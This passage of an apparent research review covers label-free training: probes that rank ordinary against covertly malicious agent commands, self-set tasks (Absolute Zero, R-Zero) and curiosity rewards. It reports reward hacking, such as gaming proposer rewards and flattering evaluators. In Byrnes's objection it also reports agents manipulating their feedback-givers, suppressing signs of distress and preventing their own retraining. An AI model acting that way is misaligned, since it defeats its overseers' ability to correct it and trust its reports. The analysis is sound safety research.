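A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands from an AI agent that was either doing an ordinary computer task or secretly installing malware. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a malicious and a safe sequence in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87, while the same probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.67.

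Unsupervised methods did poorly here even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length. The data also contain an accidental clue that could have made the task easier. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

#### Political opinions treated as facts

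The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with claims such as that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to political opinions. The team measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from the mathematics:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

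Here $G$ stands for the mathematics scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The value is near 100% if all political claims get the same middling score, and 50% if the two sets of scores look alike.

Some methods ranked the mathematics well, scoring above 0.8 on the measure used for the commands. But no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the averages are equal, 60% means political scores vary two thirds as much as mathematical ones. CCS mainly learnt to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting made a more worrying mistake and eventually labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

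The mixture is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and the sharp difference between its halves probably caused the CCS result. They also didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model on its own labels, which is how Wen and colleagues got their best results. But they gave the unsupervised probes some help by using correct labels, which nobody would have in practice, to choose which layer of the network to read and which end of the scale meant "true".

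### Ensembles and easy examples

If truth is salient but not the most salient feature, a method that finds several features might include it. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined up to 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In one version, they chose each probe's sign so that it agreed with the rest. This keeps the probes from cancelling out, but it doesn't help when most of them track the same distracting feature.

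The team also used the labelled number comparisons to guide the search. One method trained a probe on both these labels and the CCS loss. Another gave more weight to probes that ranked the number comparisons well. Its formula gives a probe with a ranking score of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but a single such probe alongside 255 at chance would still have only 18% of the total weight.

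Neither remedy worked reliably. PCA ensembles were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political stance on LIAR, but they did not overcome the distraction in the news comments. Easy labels alone were best at detecting malicious commands with the larger model but did poorly with the smaller one. The team also tried a normalisation method that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced to deal with distracting features, but it did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt included the professor.

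Easy labels also can't separate what is true from what most people believe, because the two are the same on easy questions. These tests don't measure that limitation. Statements about which number is larger have no political content, so they can show that a probe follows politics instead of truth, but they can't show whether it follows common belief.

### What this means for values

For a quality like helpfulness, which has no answer key, a coherence objective will return the concept most natural to the model given the prompt's wording. This may be the concept the developers meant, but it could also be politeness, length or agreement with the user. Any of these can produce consistent labels that predict one another well, so a high score is not evidence that the model has found the intended concept.

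The liberal answers show how this could happen. Nobody asked the model to take a political side, and the method had no term that favoured one. Any pattern that made the labels easy to predict was enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements, partly because people's moral frameworks differ so much that correct labels are hard to construct. Because of the same disagreement, there may be several coherent sets of moral labels, and the score could select one that nobody chose.

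Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Self-labelling is most useful where reliable labels don't exist, which is also where developers can't measure its accuracy. Their example is a system meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Its developers might learn that it had been detecting the wrong thing only after a serious failure.

### Stronger models and human checks

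There is some evidence that self-labelling works better with stronger models, which may represent the intended concepts more clearly. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels with Llama 8B, but about equally well with Llama 70B. The easy-to-hard probe also did better on malicious commands with the larger model. But both comparisons involve only two model sizes, and the 70-billion-parameter model still treated political opinions as facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect stronger models to become better at simulating other people's beliefs too, which would add plausible distractions. Canavan and colleagues tested the professor and the political statements only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether they would mislead a larger one. A stronger model would not solve the poem test, because the prompt contains no hint of the preference for the sun.

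People can also check a sample of the labels. Wen and colleagues say that humans must still confirm that a model interprets written principles as intended. This would be easy for the poems, because random labels would match the person's preference on all of 20 pairs only about once in a million tries.

Checking the model's labels is much harder on tasks that people do badly. Suppose a reviewer is right 60% of the time, as the annotators in the blog-post task were, and the model is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer and the model will agree on 56% of examples. Labels chosen at random would agree with the reviewer on 50%. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the reviewer could not reliably use it to tell good labels from useless ones.

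Some checks need no correct labels. Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant features to the prompts and testing whether the labels change with them. If a label changes when only the professor's opinion changes, the label isn't based on the mathematics. Developers could run this test even on questions that nobody can answer, but only for irrelevant features they have thought of.

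## What does a model learn when it sets its own tasks?

In the experiments so far, the questions nearly always came from people or existing text, even when the model supplied the answers or labels. Several groups have instead had a model write its own questions. The idea comes from self-play in games. As *SPADE* (2026) recounts, DeepMind's AlphaZero learnt chess, shogi and Go without any human games. The rules of a game determine who has won, so AlphaZero didn't need an outside judge. A model that writes its own questions needs another way to check whether an answer is right.

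Most of these methods use two roles, a proposer that writes a task and a solver that attempts it several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for tasks of a suitable difficulty. As the solver improves, old tasks become easy and the proposer gets less reward for them, which pushes it to write harder ones.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model play both roles and used a code executor, a program that runs Python, as the judge. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program reverses a list and then drops the first item, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. The executor can check three kinds of task:

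- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Here [1, 2, 7] would also be correct, because the program turns it into [2, 1] as well.
- **Induction:** the solver sees half of a set of input–output pairs and a short message from the proposer, and writes a program. The executor tests this program on the other half.

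The executor, not the proposer, computes the outputs for each task. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and adds new inputs and the message. The executor rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the prompt included some of the proposer's earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one.

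If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

$$r_{\text{AZ}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

PretrainZero uses the same rule to choose which words to hide. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format. Either role loses a full point for badly formatted output.

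Zhao and colleagues describe this as training with zero data because no questions come from outside. But people still chose the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts and decided what makes a task worth setting.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three coding tests and six mathematics tests. The last column is the mean of the two averages.

| Model | Training questions | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
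|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Absolute Zero | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with Absolute Zero | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| with AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 in coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the Coder version of their model beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general model, and when both start from that model, Open-Reasoner-Zero is 1.8 points ahead. Self-set tasks therefore came close to human-written ones without clearly surpassing them.

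The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, since all the tasks were about code. Starting from the same Coder model, Absolute Zero raised the mathematics average by 15.2 points and AceCoder-Rule by 4.6. But some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in a readable form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's post-trained version, scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as the general model trained with Absolute Zero. The paper has no control run with a random reward.

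Larger Coder models gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method with human-written problems. It also occasionally wrote about outsmarting people, which the team flagged as a safety concern.

Training the proposer mattered fairly little. When the team trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the general model still scored 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7.0 for the full method. Removing types of task lowered the score more, to 43.3 when only deduction remained.

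### R-Zero

Most questions are not about the output of a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the executor with a majority vote. They start with two copies of the same base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and repeat these steps:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver, which stays fixed for now, answers each one several times.
2. GRPO updates the Challenger, with the highest reward for questions on which half of the answers agree.
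3. The updated Challenger writes a new set of questions.
4. The Solver answers them, and its most frequent answer to each becomes the label.
5. GRPO trains the Solver on a filtered set of these questions and labels.

The main part of the Challenger's reward is

$$r_{\text{R-Zero}}=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that match the majority. The reward also includes a penalty for questions whose wording is close to that of others in the same batch. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out, $p$ depends on the answer the Solver votes for, even if the Challenger has proposed a different one.

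### Which tasks each reward favours

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each task, and for the moment treat agreement with the majority as success.

| Successful attempts | Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Absolute Zero's reward is highest for tasks that the solver can barely solve. R-Zero's reward is highest for tasks on which the solver's answers are evenly split, and is equally low for tasks the solver almost always fails and tasks it has nearly mastered.

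In practice, the difference is smaller than the table suggests, because the success rate is an estimate from a few attempts. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $s$, Absolute Zero's average reward is

$$(1-s)-(1-s)^n$$

The second term is the probability that every attempt fails, in which case the reward is 0 instead of 1. With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65 for tasks with a true success rate of about 26%. It is 0.53 at 12.5% and 0.50 at 50%. More attempts would move the peak towards harder tasks, to a success rate of about 6% with 64 attempts.

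A more important difference is that $s$ measures correctness, while $p$ measures agreement. If one of eight answers is right and four share the same mistake, the success rate $s$ is 12.5% but the majority share $p$ is 50%. R-Zero gives the Challenger its full reward and trains the Solver with the shared mistake as the label.

### How R-Zero changes over three rounds

The project page for *R-Zero* gives results for two base models. The overall score averages mathematics with SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBEH, a test of difficult reasoning. In the second row, the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger.

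| Training | 4B, mathematics | 4B, overall | 8B, mathematics | 8B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3 base model) | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 | 34.3 | 53.4 | 37.9 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 8-billion-parameter model kept improving slowly, while the smaller one got slightly worse overall in the third round because its MMLU-Pro score fell from 53.8% to 51.5%. The untrained Challenger's questions account for a quarter to a half of the final gain, depending on the model and the measure. Training the Challenger therefore made more difference here than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero.

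R-Zero's largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where the smaller model started at 37.4%. In Li and colleagues' tests, imitation training alone raised the same base model to 59.7%, though their set-up may differ. R-Zero may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the model to answer multiple-choice questions properly.

Meanwhile, the labels' accuracy, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third and final round, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Harder questions explain at least part of this drop. The rest could be drift, in which the Solver's mistakes in one round get more votes in the next.

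Scores held up better than label accuracy did. This could be because unrelated errors cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found. If so, we can infer little about a longer run from three short rounds, because repeated training on its own votes could make the Solver's errors more alike.

### Difficult tasks with little to learn

Both formulas for the proposer's reward measure only how often the solver currently succeeds or agrees with itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as a measure of how much the solver would improve by practising a task, but a task can be difficult for reasons unrelated to learning.

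The answer to "How many squares are there on a chessboard?" is 64 if only the small squares count and 204 if squares of every size do. If the Solver gives each answer half of the time, the Challenger gets the full reward. The vote then picks one answer more or less by chance, and the Solver learns to prefer it. The question was difficult only because it was ambiguous, so practice on it teaches a convention rather than mathematics. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes a related criticism, that the reward measures only how confused the solver is. That paper aims to teach a model to use tools, and a confusing question may not need any.

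An executor prevents this in deduction tasks, because a deterministic program has one output for each input. Induction tasks can still be ambiguous. If a program turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 4, it might turn 4 into 8 by doubling or into 7 by adding one more each time. The proposer's message is meant to resolve the ambiguity, but Absolute Zero does not constrain its content. A vague message makes the task harder and can raise the proposer's reward.

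Some unambiguous tasks are also poor training material. For example, a program could do a thousand steps of arithmetic and return the remainder after dividing the result by 8. A solver could learn almost nothing by guessing the answer, but it would be right about one time in eight. That is close to the success rate that Absolute Zero rewards most.

Tasks can also be ambiguous in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026). The proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, together with a formal model and code that calls a mathematical solver. The model in the solver role receives only the words and must reconstruct the formal model and code. If the words omit a constraint that the code contains, a sensible reconstruction can give the wrong result.

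These possibilities make training curves hard to interpret. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small amount of human supervision to R-Zero. Its solver's accuracy dropped sharply whenever the challenger supplied new questions. The paper attributes the drops to harder questions, but ambiguous questions or worse labels would also lower accuracy.

### Loss of variety

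A proposer can also find one kind of task with the right difficulty and keep setting it. Asking for tasks unlike earlier ones seems to help. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt without earlier examples, the average mathematics score fell by about 5 points. They also noticed signs of collapse when the prompt favoured recent examples over ones drawn at random from all earlier tasks.

Explicit rewards for variety were less successful. The team rewarded the proposer for code that differed from the examples and for unusual inputs or outputs, but neither reward made a significant difference. They also required some new programs to use older ones, hoping that complexity would build up. But the model often wrote a program that just returned the older program's result, which met the requirement without making the task harder.

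R-Zero's penalty uses BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, to compare questions. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps this penalty. The penalty discourages near-copies within a batch, but a Challenger could avoid it by asking for the same calculation about trains in one question and water tanks in the next.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) goes further and claims that methods of this kind collapse after a few rounds because proposers drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. The published R-Zero scores look more like a plateau than a collapse. The formulas also give no reward for tasks that are always solved, so something else, such as a loss of variety, would have to cause a drift towards trivial tasks. Unsolvable tasks are a more direct risk for R-Zero, because a Solver's answers can split evenly between two wrong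 ones.

### Attempts to improve the proposer

Several papers from 2026 change how the proposer is rewarded or which of its tasks the solver trains on. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when three solvers disagree. Two are the same model sampled at different temperatures, and the third is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The paper compares this method fairly directly with R-Zero, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the same tests and scoring for every model. Compared with R-Zero after one round, accuracy was 1.2 points higher on MATH-500, 1.3 on AMC and 1.5 on a set of Olympiad problems.

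The new version also had an extra round of Challenger and Solver training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In Huang and colleagues' results, a second round of ordinary R-Zero added about 0.4 points in mathematics. The reward could therefore still have a real but small effect, although the tests differ. The third solver also introduces a model that has probably been trained on human preferences.

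Another approach is to control which tasks reach the solver. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) places a gate between the proposer and the training pool. The gate is separate from the reward, so it can remove a bad task even when the proposer's reward favours it. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, discards any task whose completion it can't verify and gives the proposer no reward for it. It also rewards the solver for completing parts of a task, since the solver may complete whole tasks too rarely to learn from them.

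*CompassPlay* (2026) changes the proposer's reward instead, and uses either Python or the compiler for Lean, a language for formal proofs, as its judge. Lean extends self-set tasks to mathematical proofs, but only for claims correctly translated into formal language.

### When nothing can check the answer

R-Zero has no executor to check answers, so the rewards for both roles depend on how many of the Solver's answers match its majority answer. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of them match, and the Solver's is highest when all of them do. Training therefore finds questions on which the Solver's answers are split and makes those answers more consistent. The Solver learns something true only when its majority answer is correct on these questions, where its answers agree least.

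There is some reason to expect this in mathematics, because correct methods tend to lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. This pattern doesn't hold for questions about how to comfort a friend or write a good essay, which also have no short final answer to vote on.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions by adding a third role, a Judge that learns along with the other two. The Judge trains on pairs of answers ranked in advance. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, and an answer the Solver built by breaking the question into parts ranks above one it wrote in a single go. Chu and colleagues identify the Judge's continued training as the main cause of sustained improvement.

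This avoids training the Judge on its own scores, but it relies on two assumptions about which procedure gives better answers. These assumptions may hold on average but fail for a particular pair. If answers built from parts are usually longer, the Judge could learn to prefer longer answers, just as a coherence search can settle on a feature that nobody intended.

### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose a much broader source of checks in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that strong systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their actions.

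"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to human preference training mainly because it relies on what the paper calls prejudgement. For example, an expert judges a cake recipe without anyone baking the cake. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. A grounded reward instead measures the result, for example by asking the person who ate the cake whether it was tasty. People can therefore still provide feedback, as long as they report on consequences. Other signals could include exam results for a language tutor, heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change.

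"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a system trained only on human reasoning inherits its mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and it would have needed experiments to move beyond them. The paper's example of success is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is strong evidence for learning from an exact check, but weaker evidence for learning from signals such as heart rates or profits, which are only loosely connected to what people want.

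Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single signal would not make a general assistant do what its users want. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the goal were "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would change over time according to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top level and measurements from the world at the lower one, so a small amount of human data guides a lot of independent learning.

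### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but argues that nobody knows a safe reward for it. His first argument is that an agent could hack its reward. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a user's Spanish results could bribe the examiner. Human feedback doesn't solve this, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the person who gives it.

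He doesn't think the second level helps either. Suppose the user's feedback determines which of several reward functions is used, each combining a hundred signals. If a capable agent would behave dangerously under all of them, a better way of choosing can't produce a safe result.

Byrnes also argues that an agent may not pursue its reward at all. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by what it has learnt to value, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations. He compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug even though taking it would be pleasant. Developers can normally correct such differences by retraining, but an agent that planned well enough could foresee the correction and prevent it.

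Small-scale experiments support the argument about reward hacking well. In a harmless case, Absolute Zero produced programs that merely returned an older program's result. More seriously, policies learnt to flatter Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to rewards being written in code rather than natural language. But Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator answered questions in plain English and was still exploited, so using natural language is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

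The claim that every combination of signals would be dangerous is harder to assess. Byrnes supports it with examples rather than a proof, and it assumes agents that can control the people and instruments that measure their success. He distinguishes these agents from current language models, which he thinks get much of their decent behaviour from human text. Absolute Zero and R-Zero start from such models, so they offer little evidence about an agent that learns mainly from experience.

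Silver said in a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs a great deal of research. He hopes that an agent that responds to signs of human distress would change course before it did much harm. Byrnes replies that the agent could instead learn to suppress the signs. Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give an agent less reason to seek control, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from learning by experience.

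## What would a language model rewarded for curiosity seek?

The proposers in the previous section earned their reward by setting tasks that a solver found difficult. A curiosity reward requires no tasks. A system earns it by encountering something that it failed to predict, has rarely seen or is still learning about. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to 1991 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The behaviour that results depends a great deal on which kind of curiosity the formula describes.

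### Three rewards and a coin

Suppose an agent in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and then observes $s'$. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used prediction error as the reward:

$$r_{\text{error}}=-\log_2 p(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's own predictive model. The less probable it considered the observation, the higher the reward.

A novelty reward depends on how often the agent has been somewhere before. A common version is

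$$r_{\text{novelty}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Learning progress is the amount by which the agent's predictions have improved:

$$r_{\text{progress}}=\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_{\text{new}}$$

The two terms are the losses of the predictive model before and after its latest update.

Tossing coins shows how the three rewards differ. In the table, the agent starts by giving heads a probability of 50% and learns from what it sees.

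| Coin | Prediction error per toss | Novelty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit for ever | Falls towards 0 | 0 |
| Heads 90% of the time | 1 bit at first, later 0.47 bits for ever | Falls towards 0 | 0.53 bits in total, then 0 |
| Heads and tails in turn | 1 bit at first, later 0 | Falls towards 0 | 1 bit in total, then 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps receiving rewards for watching tosses of a fair coin, although it has nothing left to learn about the coin. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it receives rewards only while it is picking up a pattern. A reward for novelty depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the last toss, there are only two states, and both soon become familiar. If it is the last 20 tosses, there are more than a million, so the agent can keep earning rewards from the same coin for a very long time.

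Learning progress sounds like the best of the three, and researchers proposed it early on as a remedy for randomness, but it is hard to measure because a single prediction can improve or get worse by luck. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate the previous model's average error, then subtract the current error from that estimate. They report that agents trained this way explored more of a noisy maze than agents with earlier curiosity rewards, and scored higher on Atari games.

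### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended. They still outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network encoded the screen. Losing a life sent an agent back to the beginning, which it could already predict, so it learnt to stay alive. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

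Burda and colleagues think this worked because game designers reward skilful players with new things to see. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

They also expected randomness to cause trouble. Even with a perfect predictive model, the average prediction error equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will look for the most random events it can find. They tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Agents without curiosity never got there, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learnt to get there every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed down drastically, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training.

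Novelty bonuses can have the same weakness. In random network distillation, one of the best-known, a fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into numbers and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the prediction error, which is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and watching it produced the highest novelty rewards.

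### Random text

For a language model, the equivalent of the television is a random string. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each is equally likely, even a perfect predictor's error averages 16.6 bits per token, and no other source of tokens is harder to predict. If a model's only reward is its surprise at the tokens it writes, its average reward is the entropy of its own distribution, so the optimal policy gives every token the same probability and produces gibberish. If the model instead chose what to read, a reward for prediction error would favour encrypted files and tables of random numbers over novels and proofs.

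A reward for strings that have never occurred before is just as easy to earn. The model could add a few random characters to each answer, or count upwards. A novelty measure that compares meanings would be harder to satisfy, but the model could then look for text that the measure wrongly scores as new.

A model rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for fresh random text, but it can memorise random text that stays the same. If it reads one page of a telephone directory repeatedly, it predicts the page better each time, and would be rewarded until it knew the page by heart. Developers could prevent this by measuring progress on text the model has not yet read, so that only patterns that carry over would count. The model would still get the same reward for learning the rules of chemistry as for learning those of an invented card game, if both were equally easy to learn.

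### Curiosity as a bonus for reasoning

The language-model experiments have the more modest purpose of keeping the model exploring during training. Training with verifiable rewards often makes a model settle early on a few ways of answering. Its entropy drops, and its rollouts stop finding better solutions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes novelty and curiosity as auxiliary rewards that push training towards reasoning the model has rarely tried.

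#### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting how often the model produced similar solutions. They sorted solutions into cells using a numerical summary of each solution's text, intending to reward those in rarely visited cells. Most solutions ended up in the same few cells, so the counts were of little use for distinguishing different reasoning.

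They then used the model's surprise at its own answer:

$$B(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The bonus joins the ordinary reward $r$ for a right or wrong answer, with a cap:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\Big)$$

The number $\alpha$ scales the surprise, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega$ is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\kappa=4$ and $\omega=1$. Right answers then earn between 1 and 1.25, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.75, so surprise can never make a wrong answer worth more than a right one. The bonus gives unusual right answers the highest reward and leaves confident mistakes with the lowest.

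Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO's competition problems. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 48.2% with GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. The gain on each of the two AIME tests was about 2.5 points, or less than one of the 30 questions. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts on AIME 2024 rose more clearly, from 41.9% to 48.5%.

The schedule for the bonus's weight mattered as much as the bonus itself. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the curve. Keeping the weight high at first and then removing the bonus abruptly worked best. A permanent reward for surprise also kept the policy's entropy fluctuating, so the policy never settled on its best answers.

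The bonus had the useful side effect of keeping the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present early on but disappeared over time.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for PPO that comes closer to measuring novelty. Several small networks, each trained on a different sample of past rollouts, estimate the expected reward of a partly written answer. The bonus is larger where their estimates differ more, and the estimates converge as similar rollouts recur. With four estimators, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5%.

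#### Rewarding unusual mistakes

The method of Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, first went by the name i-MENTOR and is now called IMAGINE. It applies random network distillation to whole answers, but gives the bonus only to wrong ones:

$$\hat A_{\text{new}}=\hat A_{\text{old}}+\mathbb 1[\text{wrong}]\cdot R_{\text{novelty}}(x,y)$$

The bonus is added after GRPO has computed the advantages, so it can't turn a correct answer's positive advantage negative. It is at most 0.5 at the start of training and then declines.

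The experiments used groups of five rollouts and a small reward for correct formatting, which this example ignores. If all five answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from GRPO alone, but the bonus gives the most unusual wrong answer an advantage of 0.5, making it more likely. If one answer is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.5, which the bonus can at most cancel. The method therefore encourages variety most on problems the model can't yet solve.

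The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. The easier Countdown puzzles use three or four numbers, and the harder ones always use four.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with the novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Countdown, four numbers | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 36.7 |

The 22% improvement that Gao and colleagues report on AIME 2024 is relative, and amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. The gain on the harder version of Countdown is more convincing, although results varied by about five points between runs. An ablation on the easier version added the parts of the method one at a time. Rewarding novelty in all answers raised accuracy to 69.4%, rewarding it only in wrong answers gave 70.7%, and adding the reward after computing the advantages gave 71.3%. The last two gains are each smaller than the variation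 between runs.

The AIME results also show that the variety was temporary. With eight attempts per question, the trained model solved no more questions than with one. The bonus may have helped the model find better methods during training, but the trained model still gave nearly the same answers on every attempt.

Novelty may not have been the cause. The networks that measure it have layers of only 16, 8 and 1 units, and can hardly detect whether two arguments differ in substance. Gao and colleagues compared their method with other temperatures and KL penalties, but a random bonus of the same size would be a better control. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical representations of whole answers. This needs no extra training, but it depends on those representations capturing differences in reasoning.

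#### Curiosity without a task

The main experiments with CDE and IMAGINE all keep the reward for correct answers, so they don't show what a language model would do if curiosity were its only reward. Burda's game agents are the closest evidence, but they had the advantage of playing games with only a few actions, where most random sequences of actions lead back to the start. Nothing comparable stops a language model from writing random text.

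### Why opposite rewards can both raise scores

CDE's bonus is the negative of the average log probability that He and colleagues used as a confidence reward. CDE rewards a model more for answers to which it assigns low probability, and their method does the opposite, yet both have raised scores in mathematics.

The check on answers explains much of this. In CDE, the true answer still determines which rollouts training reinforces, and surprise only changes how strongly. Exploration helps because a check can't reward an answer that never appears. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of containing it. Raising the probability to 5% increases that chance to 34%. If sharpening cuts the probability to 0.1%, the chance falls below 1%.

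Confidence rewards have no such check, but they can quickly bring out answers the model already favours and improve its formatting. CDE's accuracy, by contrast, rose more slowly than plain GRPO's at first and overtook it only later. GRPO with true answers raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.2% to 48.2%, and adding curiosity raised it another 2.4 points.

This suggests using exploration while a model is still finding methods, then sharpening once it has found good ones. CDE's best schedule similarly removes the bonus partway through.

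### Would a maximally curious AI value people?

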